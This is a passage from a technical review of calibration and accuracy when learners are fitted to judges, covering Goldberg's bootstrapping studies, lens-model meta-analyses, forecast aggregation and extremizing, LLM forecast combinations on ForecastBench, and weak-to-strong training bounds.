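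The first term is the gain from applying the judge's own weights consistently. The second is the loss of any knowledge of the judge's that a weighted sum cannot express, such as the significance of two high scores occurring together. The equation outperforms the judge when the gain exceeds the loss. For the typical psychologist, the gain is 0.072 and the loss is 0.046, which leaves the observed 0.03.

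Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores, so it should have favoured the psychologists. *C* is positive, so they did have some valid insight into these patterns, but they gained less from it than they lost through inconsistency. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) leave the second term out of the equation because it is usually small, but in Goldberg's data a *C* of only 0.08 cancels nearly two-thirds of the gain.

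Doherty and colleagues also connect *R*ₛ with "occasion noise", the variation in one person's judgments from one occasion to another. The match is imperfect because a psychologist who always applied a mistaken rule about combinations of scores would also have a low *R*ₛ. A linear equation cannot express such a rule, so it leaves out that error as well as the noise.

### Averaging the psychologists first

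The one row of Goldberg's results in which the equation did worse supports this account. He averaged the 29 ratings of each patient and fitted an equation to the averages. The averages correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and the equation's predictions correlated 0.33. Averaging removed most of the individual noise and raised *R*ₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, so the gain from consistency fell by half, to 0.036. The loss from leaving out the psychologists' insight into patterns rose slightly, to 0.052, because the insight they shared survived the averaging.

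The average was still less accurate than the best individual, at 0.39, and the best equation, at 0.43. The best equation's accuracy implies a *G* of about 0.93, against 0.72 for the average, so its weights were close to ideal, while the average mixed good weights with poor ones. But Goldberg could identify the psychologist it came from only because he had the diagnoses. Neither a psychologist's consistency nor agreement with the other 28 reliably identified the best one. The equations of the least typical psychologists were either much better than the average or much worse. Someone without the diagnoses would have done well to use the average, or its equation if getting 29 opinions on every new patient cost too much.

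*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes another study, in which 98 psychology students predicted the first-year grades of 110 graduate students. Each psychology student's equation outperformed that student, and most of the equations outperformed the combined forecast of all 98. Averaging that many people's forecasts leaves very little individual noise, so the equations probably also removed errors that the students had in common.

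### What the form of the equation contributes

An equation can outperform an expert without having learned much from the expert. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared fitted equations with equations that had random weights. He and Bernard Corrigan chose the sign of each weight so that every cue counted in the sensible direction, then drew the sizes at random 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

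| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

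Random weights roughly matched or beat the judges' own weights in four of the five tasks, and equal weights did better in all five. This happens because weighted sums of the same cues resemble one another. If two cues are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first cue twice still correlates 0.80 with a total that counts the second cue twice. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing which cues matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found the same in hiring, where random weights that stayed the same for every candidate outperformed experts in three data sets with 847 cases.

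This weakens the usual explanation that the equation recovers a sound policy which the expert applies inconsistently. Some psychologists had a policy worth recovering, since Goldberg's best equation reached 0.43 and equal weights only 0.34. But for the typical psychologist, most of the benefit came from the linear form, which the researcher supplied. Experiments with weak-to-strong training raise a similar question about how much of the result comes from the stronger model's existing abilities.

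The form of an equation can also hurt its accuracy. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the equations fitted to their decisions 72%, and 77% of the officers outperformed their equations. Goldberg later noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed, with a few extreme values. He rescaled the ratios and refitted the equations to the same decisions, and 72% of the equations then outperformed the officers.

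### When the gain should appear

Colin Camerer reviewed the early studies in 1981 and concluded, as Armstrong reports, that bootstrapping should improve judgments under "almost any realistic task conditions". Rearranging the lens model equation shows why this is plausible. The fitted equation wins whenever

*C* < [*GR*ₑ / √(1 − *R*ₑ²)] × √((1 − *R*ₛ)/(1 + *R*ₛ)).

The right-hand side grows as the outcome becomes more predictable from the cues and as the judge's weights get closer to the ideal weights. It shrinks to zero as the judge becomes perfectly consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The version published in 2008 has 249 tasks.) On average, *G* was 0.81, *R*ₑ 0.79 and *R*ₛ 0.80. With those values, a judge would need a *C* of about 0.35 to match the equation,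 but the average *C* was 0.05. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, the threshold was only about 0.13, because the test scores predicted the diagnosis less well.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that the fitted equations had an average accuracy of 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges. The advantage was larger when judges were inexperienced or inconsistent, when they had no chance to learn the task, and when the outcome was easier to predict. These figures probably make the equations look somewhat better than they are. Most of the tasks came from laboratories, and where a paper did not report *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which rules out the equation doing worse than the judge.

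Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, used stricter criteria for including studies. They excluded those in which judges received feedback, reasoning that people seldom get it at work, and kept 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 equations. The equations outperformed the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07.

| Field | Tasks | Average gain in correlation | 95% confidence interval |
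|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The intervals overlap so much that the differences between fields may be due to chance, and Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the field matters. The figure for psychology depends heavily on one study of eight students, in which two of the four tasks showed gains of 0.73 and 0.67. The average gain among experts in psychology was 0.03.

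The effect of expertise is just as unclear. The average gain was 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices, which fits the idea that experts have more valid knowledge that a linear equation fails to capture. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected the correlations for measurement error and similar distortions, in the 44 tasks that allowed it, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and the gain over experts (0.22) was larger than the gain over novices (0.17). The corrected figures estimate what better measurement would have shown, so the uncorrected 0.07 is the better guide to how much replacing these judges with equations would have helped. Only one study compared experts and novices on the same tasks. Four weather forecasters, two of them students, predicted temperature and precipitation, and the equations fitted to their forecasts did no better than the forecasters on any of the four tasks.

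### Errors that survive the fitting

Fitting an equation to experts' decisions cannot correct the weight they give each factor. Armstrong describes a case from 1917 in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the yield. An equation fitted to a typical expert's ratings predicted the experts' ratings closely but hardly predicted the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

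A study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, shows how much knowledge an equation can miss in this way. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded what they saw on several scales and then rated the overall severity. Dawes recounts that these overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. Kaufmann and Wittmann report a gain of −0.01 from fitting equations to the ratings. Yet an equation fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the pathologists' recorded observations. The pathologists had noticed the right things, but the right way to combine them could be learned only from the survival times, not from the ratings.

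Armstrong reviewed 11 studies and found the equations more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In that one, 116 interviewers rated the prospects of Israeli conscripts. Their ratings correlated 0.230 with later disciplinary records, and the equations' predictions correlated 0.216. Armstrong's explanation is that the interviewers gave credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with discipline, and that the equations applied this wrong rule more consistently. That cannot be the full explanation, because under the lens model equation, weights that are right on balance, as these were, predict better when applied more consistently, even if they are flawed. The interviewers must also have known something useful that the equations did not capture.

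### From correlation to calibration

All these results are correlations, which don't depend on the scale of the ratings. If a forecaster replaced probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% with 40%, 50% and 60%, their correlation with the outcomes would stay the same, but their calibration could be very different. Dawes defends the measure because most practical choices, such as which students to admit, depend only on how well a judge ranks the candidates. These studies are therefore evidence that a learner can rank cases better than its judge, but they don't show whether it is better calibrated.

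Goldberg's ratings could not have settled the matter anyway, because they were not probabilities. The psychologists had to spread their ratings for each clinic's sample over the 11 steps in a fixed bell shape, although the share of psychotic patients ranged from 37% to 64% between clinics. A psychologist who thought most of a clinic's patients were psychotic could not express this in the ratings.

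Someone who had the diagnoses could use them to convert the ratings into probabilities and measure how much the better ordering improves the Brier score. With the best straight-line conversion, the score is *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*²), where *a* is the share of patients who were psychotic, here 47%, and *r* is the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses. Giving every patient a 47% probability scores 0.249. The typical psychologist's ratings would score about 0.230, the typical equation's 0.225 and the best equation's 0.203.

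A few of the judges in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection did state probabilities. Equations scored 0.07 higher than nine physicians who estimated the chance of coronary artery disease, and 0.01 lower than seven meteorologists who estimated the chance of hail. But these scores are correlations too, so they don't measure calibration.

The fitting method itself gives some idea of the effect on calibration. Predictions from a least-squares equation are less spread out than the judgments it was fitted to, by a factor of *R*ₛ. With Goldberg's typical value of 0.77, an equation fitted to a psychologist's probabilities would make them about a quarter less extreme, which would reduce overconfidence caused by noise but make an underconfident psychologist's probabilities even more underconfident. The average prediction always equals the average judgment in the cases used for the fitting, so the equation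 keeps any constant error in full.

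## Forecasting tournaments and the recalibration of many people's estimates

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities, which Goldberg's data lacked. Participants state the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and the organisers later record whether it did. Each participant is a judge, and the learner is a formula that combines their probabilities into one.

Much of the evidence comes from a tournament for forecasting world events, funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews several attempts to correct such forecasts with a formula. In one of them, Turner and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining correction with averaging on the same set of forecasts.

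### A correction with two numbers

Turner and colleagues used the forecasts of 1,401 volunteers on 176 questions of the form "Will X happen by date Y?" One was whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011. The volunteers answered whichever questions they liked, and some answered only one.

The correction works on log-odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The formula is

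new log-odds = *γ* × old log-odds + ln *δ*.

A slope *γ* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it. The multiplier *δ* scales the odds, so a value below 1 lowers every forecast. If both numbers equal 1, the forecasts don't change. Turner and colleagues fitted the two numbers to the outcomes of 90% of the questions and used them to forecast the other 10%. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

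| Method | Brier score | Improvement over plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | 0.153 | – |
| Average, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average | 0.141 | 8% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average the log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

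In the last two rows each volunteer has a separate slope and multiplier, and those with few forecasts get values close to the group's. With log-odds, the individual corrections improved the average score slightly, but the shared correction did better on 131 of the 176 questions, so the improvement came from a small number of questions. Khaw and colleagues had far more estimates per person for measuring differences between people.

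Turner and colleagues conclude that it is best to recalibrate first and then average the log-odds. But when everyone gets the same slope and multiplier, the order makes no difference on the log-odds scale, because a straight-line formula gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging. Their result favours averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. On the probability scale the order does matter, and averaging first did slightly better, as it did in the earlier example of the noisy judge. The difference is too small to rely on, since the 95% confidence interval for the 21.9% improvement alone runs from 8.8% to 35.4%.

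### How much of the gain is a corrected base rate

For the shared correction with log-odds, the typical fitted slope was 1.158 and the multiplier 0.497. Suppose three volunteers give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The plain average is 0.70. Their log-odds are 0.405, 0.847 and 1.386, which average 0.880, equivalent to a probability of 0.71. Multiplying the average log-odds by the slope gives 1.019, equivalent to a probability of 0.73. The multiplier then cuts the odds from 2.77 to 1.38, which gives a combined forecast of 0.58.

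The slope moved the forecast away from 50%, but the multiplier moved it back much further. With these two values, the formula lowers every forecast that starts below about 0.99.

This happened because most of the events in the data did not occur. The volunteers overestimated the chance that something would change before the deadline, and the fitted formula lowers their forecasts to compensate. The error was real and correcting it improved the score, but the size of the correction depends on how often the answer was "yes" in this collection of questions. Cross-validation cannot show whether the same correction would work on other questions, because the held-out questions came from the same collection.

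Reversing a question shows the problem. If the three volunteers are consistent, they will give probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 that the event will *not* happen. The same formula turns these into 0.15, so its forecasts for the event and its opposite add up to 0.73 instead of 1. Turner and colleagues point out that reversing all the questions would not affect performance, but that is because they would refit the formula and get the inverse multiplier. Applying the published numbers to questions where the answer is usually "yes" would make the forecasts worse.

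Some of the 26.7% improvement therefore comes from correcting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Fitting only the multiplier, with the slope fixed at 1, would give a rough estimate of how much.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasters is too timid

Averaging can also create miscalibration, as it did with the relabelled judge. If forecasters are perfectly calibrated but disagree, a fixed weighted average of their forecasts is not calibrated. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, traces this result to work by Dawid and colleagues in 1995 on pairs of forecasters, which Hora in 2004 and Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010 extended to larger groups. The average is usually too close to the base rate.

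*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two rain forecasters, to which the following table adds the average of their forecasts.

| Days | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Middle third | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Last third | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but the average of their forecasts is not. Forecaster A says 33% on the first two-thirds of the days. It rains 67% of the time in one half of that period and never in the other, so 33% is right overall. But it rains on 67% of the days when the average is 50%, and never when the average is 33%.

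The average still has a better Brier score than either forecaster, 0.204 against 0.222, because it separates the dry middle third from the rest. Its calibration score is worse, 0.056 against zero, but its refinement score is better, 0.148 against 0.222. A learner that averaged these two judges would be better informed than either but worse calibrated. If it also had outcomes, it could replace each of its two forecasts with the observed frequency and lower its Brier score to 0.148.

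A short calculation shows why this happens in general. Let *Y* be the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. When a calibrated forecaster says *x*, the average of *Y* is *x*, so the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecast. Suppose *N* calibrated forecasters all have forecasts with variance *V*, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The covariance of their average with the outcome is still *V*, but the variance of the average is only *V*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The slope of the line that best predicts the outcome from the average is the ratio of the two,

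*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

For a calibrated forecast this slope is 1. Here it is greater than 1 unless the forecasters always agree (*r* = 1), so the frequency of the event is further from the base rate than the average forecast is.

In the rain example, *r* is −0.5, so the slope is 4. It rains on 44.4% of all days. An average forecast of 50% is 5.6 points above that, and multiplying the difference by four gives 22.2 points. Adding this to 44.4% gives the correct 67%. An average of 33% is 11.1 points below 44.4%, and the same calculation gives 0%. Real forecasts are usually positively correlated and need a smaller correction. With a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 1.33 for two forecasters and approaches 2 for a large crowd.

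Other kinds of average have the same problem. Satopää imagines two calibrated doctors, one who has seen a patient's scan and one who has seen the blood test. Each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. The mean and the median are both 90%, but someone who had seen both favourable results would be more confident. He proves that if a method of combining forecasts gives a result strictly between the lowest and highest whenever they differ, it cannot make full use of what calibrated forecasters know, except in cases that require them to have infinitely detailed information.

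### Disagreement as noise and as information

The noisy judge's reports on the same kind of case differed only through random error, whereas the rain forecasters differ because they know different things. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) models all disagreement as the result of such differences in knowledge. It assumes that each forecaster has some part of the available information and states the correct probability given that part.

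A judge whose forecasts vary widely is unreliable if disagreement between judges is noise, but knows more if the disagreement reflects information, because a calibrated forecaster can depart from the base rate only when it has evidence. In the second case, the covariance between two judges' forecasts measures how much their information overlaps, and that overlap determines how far to move their average away from the base rate.

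Satopää and colleagues tested the idea on probability forecasts from the tournament and on 416 undergraduates' guesses of how much 20 people in photographs weighed. Their method, which used no outcomes, was more accurate in both cases than methods that treat disagreement as measurement error. The students had all seen the same photographs, so any difference in information came from what they noticed or used. But the method assumes that the forecasts are unbiased, so some other method has to remove the systematic errors first.

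Both sorts of disagreement leave an average too close to 50%. Baron and colleagues separate them in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is the lopsided error near the ends of the probability scale, described earlier, which pulls the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. The other reason is missing information. According to Han and Budescu's summary, forecasters who feel they lack information state less extreme probabilities because they confuse their own confidence with the confidence the best possible forecast would deserve. Baron and colleagues found that forecasts from groups of experts needed less adjustment away from 50% than those from other groups, and that medians needed less than means, as one would expect from these two explanations.

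The rain example shows that the missing information can sometimes be recovered without any outcomes. Since forecaster A is calibrated, it must rain on 67% of days in the last third. Since B is calibrated, the same is true of the first third. A's forecast of 33% for the first two-thirds can then be right only if it never rains in the middle third. Usually, however, several sets of frequencies fit the forecasts equally well, so Guo and colleagues choose the decision rule with the highest worst-case payoff across those sets. They show that this does at least as well as relying on the best single forecaster, provided the forecasters are exactly calibrated.

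Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, require the combined forecasts to be calibrated as well. In their example there are three equally common kinds of case. One expert says 30% for the first two kinds and 70% for the third, and another says 10% for the first and 60% for the other two. The second kind must then have a probability of 50%, because only 50% averages with 10% to give 30%. The combined forecasts can therefore be 10%, 50% and 70%. A computer can find such improvements efficiently if the combined forecasts may be randomised. If the forecast must always be the same for the same kind of case, even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected.

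These results depend on the judges already being calibrated, and the calculation can magnify small errors. Suppose forecaster A said 40% instead of 33% for the first two-thirds of the days. The chance of rain in the middle third would then come out as 13% instead of 0%, an error twice as large as A's. Someone supervising a learner with judges of unknown calibration can't use this method safely without outcomes to check it against.

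### When pushing the average makes it worse

The usual remedy for an average forecast that is too close to 50% is *extremizing*. The simplest version applies the log-odds formula with a slope above 1 and no multiplier, which raises forecasts above 50% and lowers those below 50%. Han and Budescu report that Mellers and colleagues tried this on the forecasts of more than 2,000 tournament participants. The best slope was above 1 overall, but below 1 in some cases.

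The push can help only if the crowd is on the right side of 50%. If the crowd gives an event a 40% chance and the slope is 2, the formula changes the forecast to 31%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.09. If it does happen, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.48. On average, the change improves the score only if the event happens on fewer than 35.4% of such occasions, the midpoint of the old and new forecasts. If the true chance is 60%, so that most of the crowd has been misled, the expected score worsens from 0.28 to 0.33, and a greater push would worsen it further.

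Even when a crowd's average forecast is on the correct side of 50%, it may need to move towards 50% rather than away from it. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, describe a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have some evidence of rain, and combining their evidence should raise the forecast. Ordinary extremizing, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, lowers it instead. Satopää and Ungar conclude that extremizing should push forecasts away from the base rate, and that 50% is the right centre only when it is the base rate.

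If the two doctors' tests provide independent evidence, you can combine their opinions by multiplying their odds that the patient is healthy and dividing by the odds before any test. If each doctor is 90% sure that the patient is healthy, each one's odds are 9 to 1.

| Share of patients who are healthy before any test | Correct combination of two 90% opinions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 95.3% |
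| 90% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 81.0% |

In the last row, both doctors are less confident than they would have been without a test, so each has found something slightly worrying. Two such findings should lower the probability further, but ordinary extremizing would raise it in every row.

The size of the push is also difficult to choose. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the slope gives the analyst an extra number to adjust. The best slope can also vary widely. Han and Budescu took two professional economists' forecasts of euro-area inflation from the same survey, in the first quarter of 2001, and calculated the slope that would have given each the best score. It was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other. These slopes were fitted in hindsight to a single outcome, so they mostly reflect where inflation ended up. A usable slope has to come from many resolved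 questions of the kind one wants to forecast.

### Whether the combination beats every judge

Turner and colleagues compared their formulas with the plain average, not with the individual volunteers, so it is unclear how many volunteers the combined forecast beat.

Part of the answer is arithmetic. On any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. The average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as its members do on average. Suppose the three volunteers who said 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were forecasting an event that happened. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, which average 0.097, while the average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. That is better than the first volunteer, the same as the second and worse than the third. A member who is consistently better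 than the others can also beat the average over many questions, as the best psychologist did against Goldberg's average of all 29.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide a direct count for language models in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They used forecasts by 70 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, on ForecastBench, which collects questions about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each made up of models that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes-or-no questions. In each group they set aside the model with the best Brier score and formed every possible pair from the rest, which gave 1,121 pairs across all the groups.

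They combined each pair in several ways. Some methods give both models equal weight. Others fit a weight for each model to the outcomes of half the questions and are scored on the other half. These weights don't have to add up to one.

| How the pair is combined | Brier score at least as good as both members | ECE at least as good as both members | Brier score at least as good as the group's best model |
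|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 66% | 42% | 6% |
| Average of the log-odds | 61% | 42% | 5% |
| Fitted weights on the log-odds | 91% | 51% | 7% |
| Fitted weights on the probabilities | 96% | 63% | 28% |

A plain average was more accurate than both of its members about two-thirds of the time, but better calibrated than both only 42% of the time. We would expect this if averaging adds information but also makes the forecasts underconfident, though the members' own biases must also play a part. Using outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration, but more than a third of the pairs were still worse calibrated than one of their members. Combining judges therefore often fails to give better calibration than each judge has alone, even when it nearly always gives better accuracy.

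### What the fitted weights correct

Peng and colleagues instead stress that in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, combined using fitted weights on their probabilities, matched or beat the best single model. But the researchers identified both the best model and the best pair from the test scores, so this doesn't show that anyone could have picked such a pair in advance. Only 28% of all pairs did as well as the best model. Larger combinations hardly helped. The number of successful groups rose to 12 with three models and was 11 again with four or five.

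Judging by the weights, some of the gain may have come from lowering the forecasts. In nine of the 16 groups, the two weights of the best pair add up to between 0.66 and 0.80, so the combination is lower than the average of the two forecasts. These nine include the five groups in which combining helped most. In a follow-up test with more shared questions, one successful pair combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weighted 0.52, with Mistral Large, weighted 0.14. If both models forecast 90%, the combined forecast is about 60%, and it can never exceed 66%. This pair had a Brier score of 0.148, against 0.177 for the best single model in its group, Claude 3 Opus.

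A combination that can't go above 66% looks more like a correction for events that seldom happen than a pooling of knowledge. It has the same effect as the multiplier of 0.497 that Turner and colleagues fitted to their volunteers' forecasts. Weights on the log-odds can't make this correction, because they leave a pair of 50% forecasts at 50%. The best log-odds pair in the same group scored only 0.170. In the other seven groups, which are mostly newer models, the weights on the probabilities add up to between 0.99 and 1.06, so there was little overall bias of this kind to remove.

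Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting one model at a time would explain the gains. They recalibrated each weaker model separately with a fitted slope and constant on the log-odds scale, the same form of correction that Turner and colleagues used. The best recalibrated model matched the group's best uncorrected model in seven of the 16 groups, but it matched the best pair in only two. This suggests that the second model usually contributes something that recalibration can't supply. However, the comparison favours the pairs. The largest group has 136 pairs but only 17 single models, and the best of a larger set tends to score better on the test questions by chance. The researchers also fitted the pairs to minimise the Brier score, the measure used in all the comparisons, but fitted the single models to a different measure.

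The benefit of combining forecasts also depended on the subject of the questions. Combining was especially successful in finance, where the best single models had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247. That is little better than always saying 50%, so a formula could easily improve their forecasts by making them less confident. In politics, the best models scored between 0.075 and 0.111, which left less room for improvement.

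### Recalibrating a forecasting system

A correction taken from other forecasts may not help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests extremizing on the average forecasts of a group of language-model runs. Earlier work had suggested that language models hedge towards 50%, so the researchers applied a slope of √3 (about 1.73) without fitting it to their own data. This slope changes a forecast of 70% to 81%. The Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

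The forecasts also became less consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error in that sum rose by 61%. Near 50%, a slope of 1.73 multiplies any difference between two forecasts by that factor, whether the difference reflects information or inconsistency.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that instead fits the slope and the constant to past outcomes. ForecastBench draws its questions from nine sources, and events may happen at very different rates from one source to another. The researchers fit one slope for all the sources but adjust the constant separately for each. They also penalise large adjustments, so that a few outcomes from a source with few questions cannot move its constant far from the others. This deals with the main weakness of Turner and colleagues' formula,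 which applied one multiplier to everything. But it requires past outcomes from every source, and a new source would have to start with the shared constant.

To test the correction on each historical forecast, the researchers fitted the formula to all the others. Those could include forecasts about the same question made on other dates, so the outcome used to test the formula could also have been used to fit it. The researchers note that the resulting estimates may be optimistic. Peng and colleagues' main test has a similar weakness, because they divided related questions at random between the fitting half and the test half. Turner and colleagues held out whole questions, which better tests whether a correction will work on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

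## Experiments with models trained on another model's answers

Most of the learners described so far were formulas with a few adjustable numbers. A language model has billions, so it can copy a judge's errors far more closely. It has also learned a great deal before it is trained on the judge's labels, and this may lead it to the right answer where the judge is wrong.

### Weak-to-strong training

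In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *weak-to-strong training* as a small-scale version of a problem they expected with future AI, when people will have to supervise models whose work they cannot check. They trained a small model, the judge, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the learner, on those labels and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 learner trained on labels from a judge about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the accuracy gap between the judge and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. When the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's responses people preferred, learners usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

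Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but some of their findings are relevant to calibration. The learners picked up some of the judges' errors. On the ChatGPT task, when the judge was much weaker than the learner, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. The most effective remedy on the language tasks was an extra training term that rewards the learner for confidence in its own answers, even where the judge disagrees. With the weakest judge and the strongest learner, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Such a term could easily make a learner overconfident, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

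Accuracy has since improved a good deal. In *Trust Functions* (2026), learners trained only on the judge's labels that a filter rated trustworthy did almost as well as learners trained on correct labels. Far fewer researchers have studied calibration.

### A bound on the change in calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put the question directly. They first measure how much the learner disagrees with the judge. If the judge gives "yes" a probability *p* and the learner gives it *q*, their disagreement on that question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

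*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. Let *d* be its average over all questions. The theorem states that the calibration error of the learner differs from that of the judge by at most

2 √(1 − e^(−*d*)).

Yao and colleagues add up the calibration errors for all possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question their measure is twice the ECE. The ECE can therefore change by at most √(1 − e^(−*d*)).

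If *d* = 0.05, roughly the disagreement between a judge that always gives 70% and a learner that always gives 55%, the square root is 0.22, so the learner's ECE may be up to 0.22 lower or higher than the judge's. Under the theorem, the learner can therefore be better calibrated than its judge, but it need not be. The bound is also very loose at the scale that matters. One judge in Yao and colleagues' experiments had an ECE of 0.049. For the theorem to rule out a perfectly calibrated learner, *d* would have to be below 0.0024, about the disagreement between 70% and 67%.

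The proof uses the average distance between each model's stated probabilities and the true ones. The learner's distance from the truth cannot differ from the judge's by more than the distance between the two models, just as two towns ten miles apart cannot differ by more than ten miles in their distance from a third. A standard inequality then limits the distance between the models in terms of *d*.

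This argument has a gap, because the proof compares the model's stated probability with the true probability of each individual case, whereas calibration compares it with how often the event happens *when the model states that probability*. The rain forecaster who always said 50% was perfectly calibrated but far from the truth every day. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example in which a small disagreement between judge and learner comes with a large difference in ECE. Half of the questions have the answer "yes" and half have the answer "no". The judge gives 50% every time, so its ECE is 0. The learner gives 51% when the answer is "yes" and 49% when it is "no", so its ECE is 0.49. The disagreement between the two is only 0.0002, for which the theorem's limit on the change in ECE would be 0.014.

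The example also works in reverse. A learner that replaces a judge's 49% and 51% with a constant 50% lowers the ECE from 0.49 to 0, a far larger drop than the theorem allows, but loses all the information in the judge's answers. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) likewise calls ECE "very discontinuous". Grouping similar confidence levels reduces such jumps but doesn't eliminate them, because two nearly equal figures can still fall into different groups.

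The theorem's bound still holds for the average distance between stated and true probabilities, which reflects ignorance as well as miscalibration. It also holds for ECE if both models are scored on the same fixed groups of questions. But the usual ECE groups the questions separately by each model's own confidence, so a small disagreement with the judge doesn't guarantee any limit on the learner's ECE.

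### When the learner's error has to fall

A separate theorem by Yao and colleagues shows that, under certain assumptions, the learner's total error is lower than the judge's by at least the disagreement that remains between them after training. It does not guarantee better calibration. Charikar and colleagues had already proved the same result for squared error in 2024, and the noisy judge in the earlier worked example fits their version. The judge's reports lay 0.2 from the learner's averages, a squared distance of 0.04, and the Brier score fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.21.

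The learner can end up closer to the truth than the judge for a geometric reason. The predictors the learner could become can be pictured as points in a region, with the judge outside it. Training moves the learner to the point in the region closest to the judge. If the region is convex (has no dents) and contains the truth, the lines from the learner to the judge and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from judge to truth is then at least the squared distance from judge to learner plus the squared distance from learner to truth.

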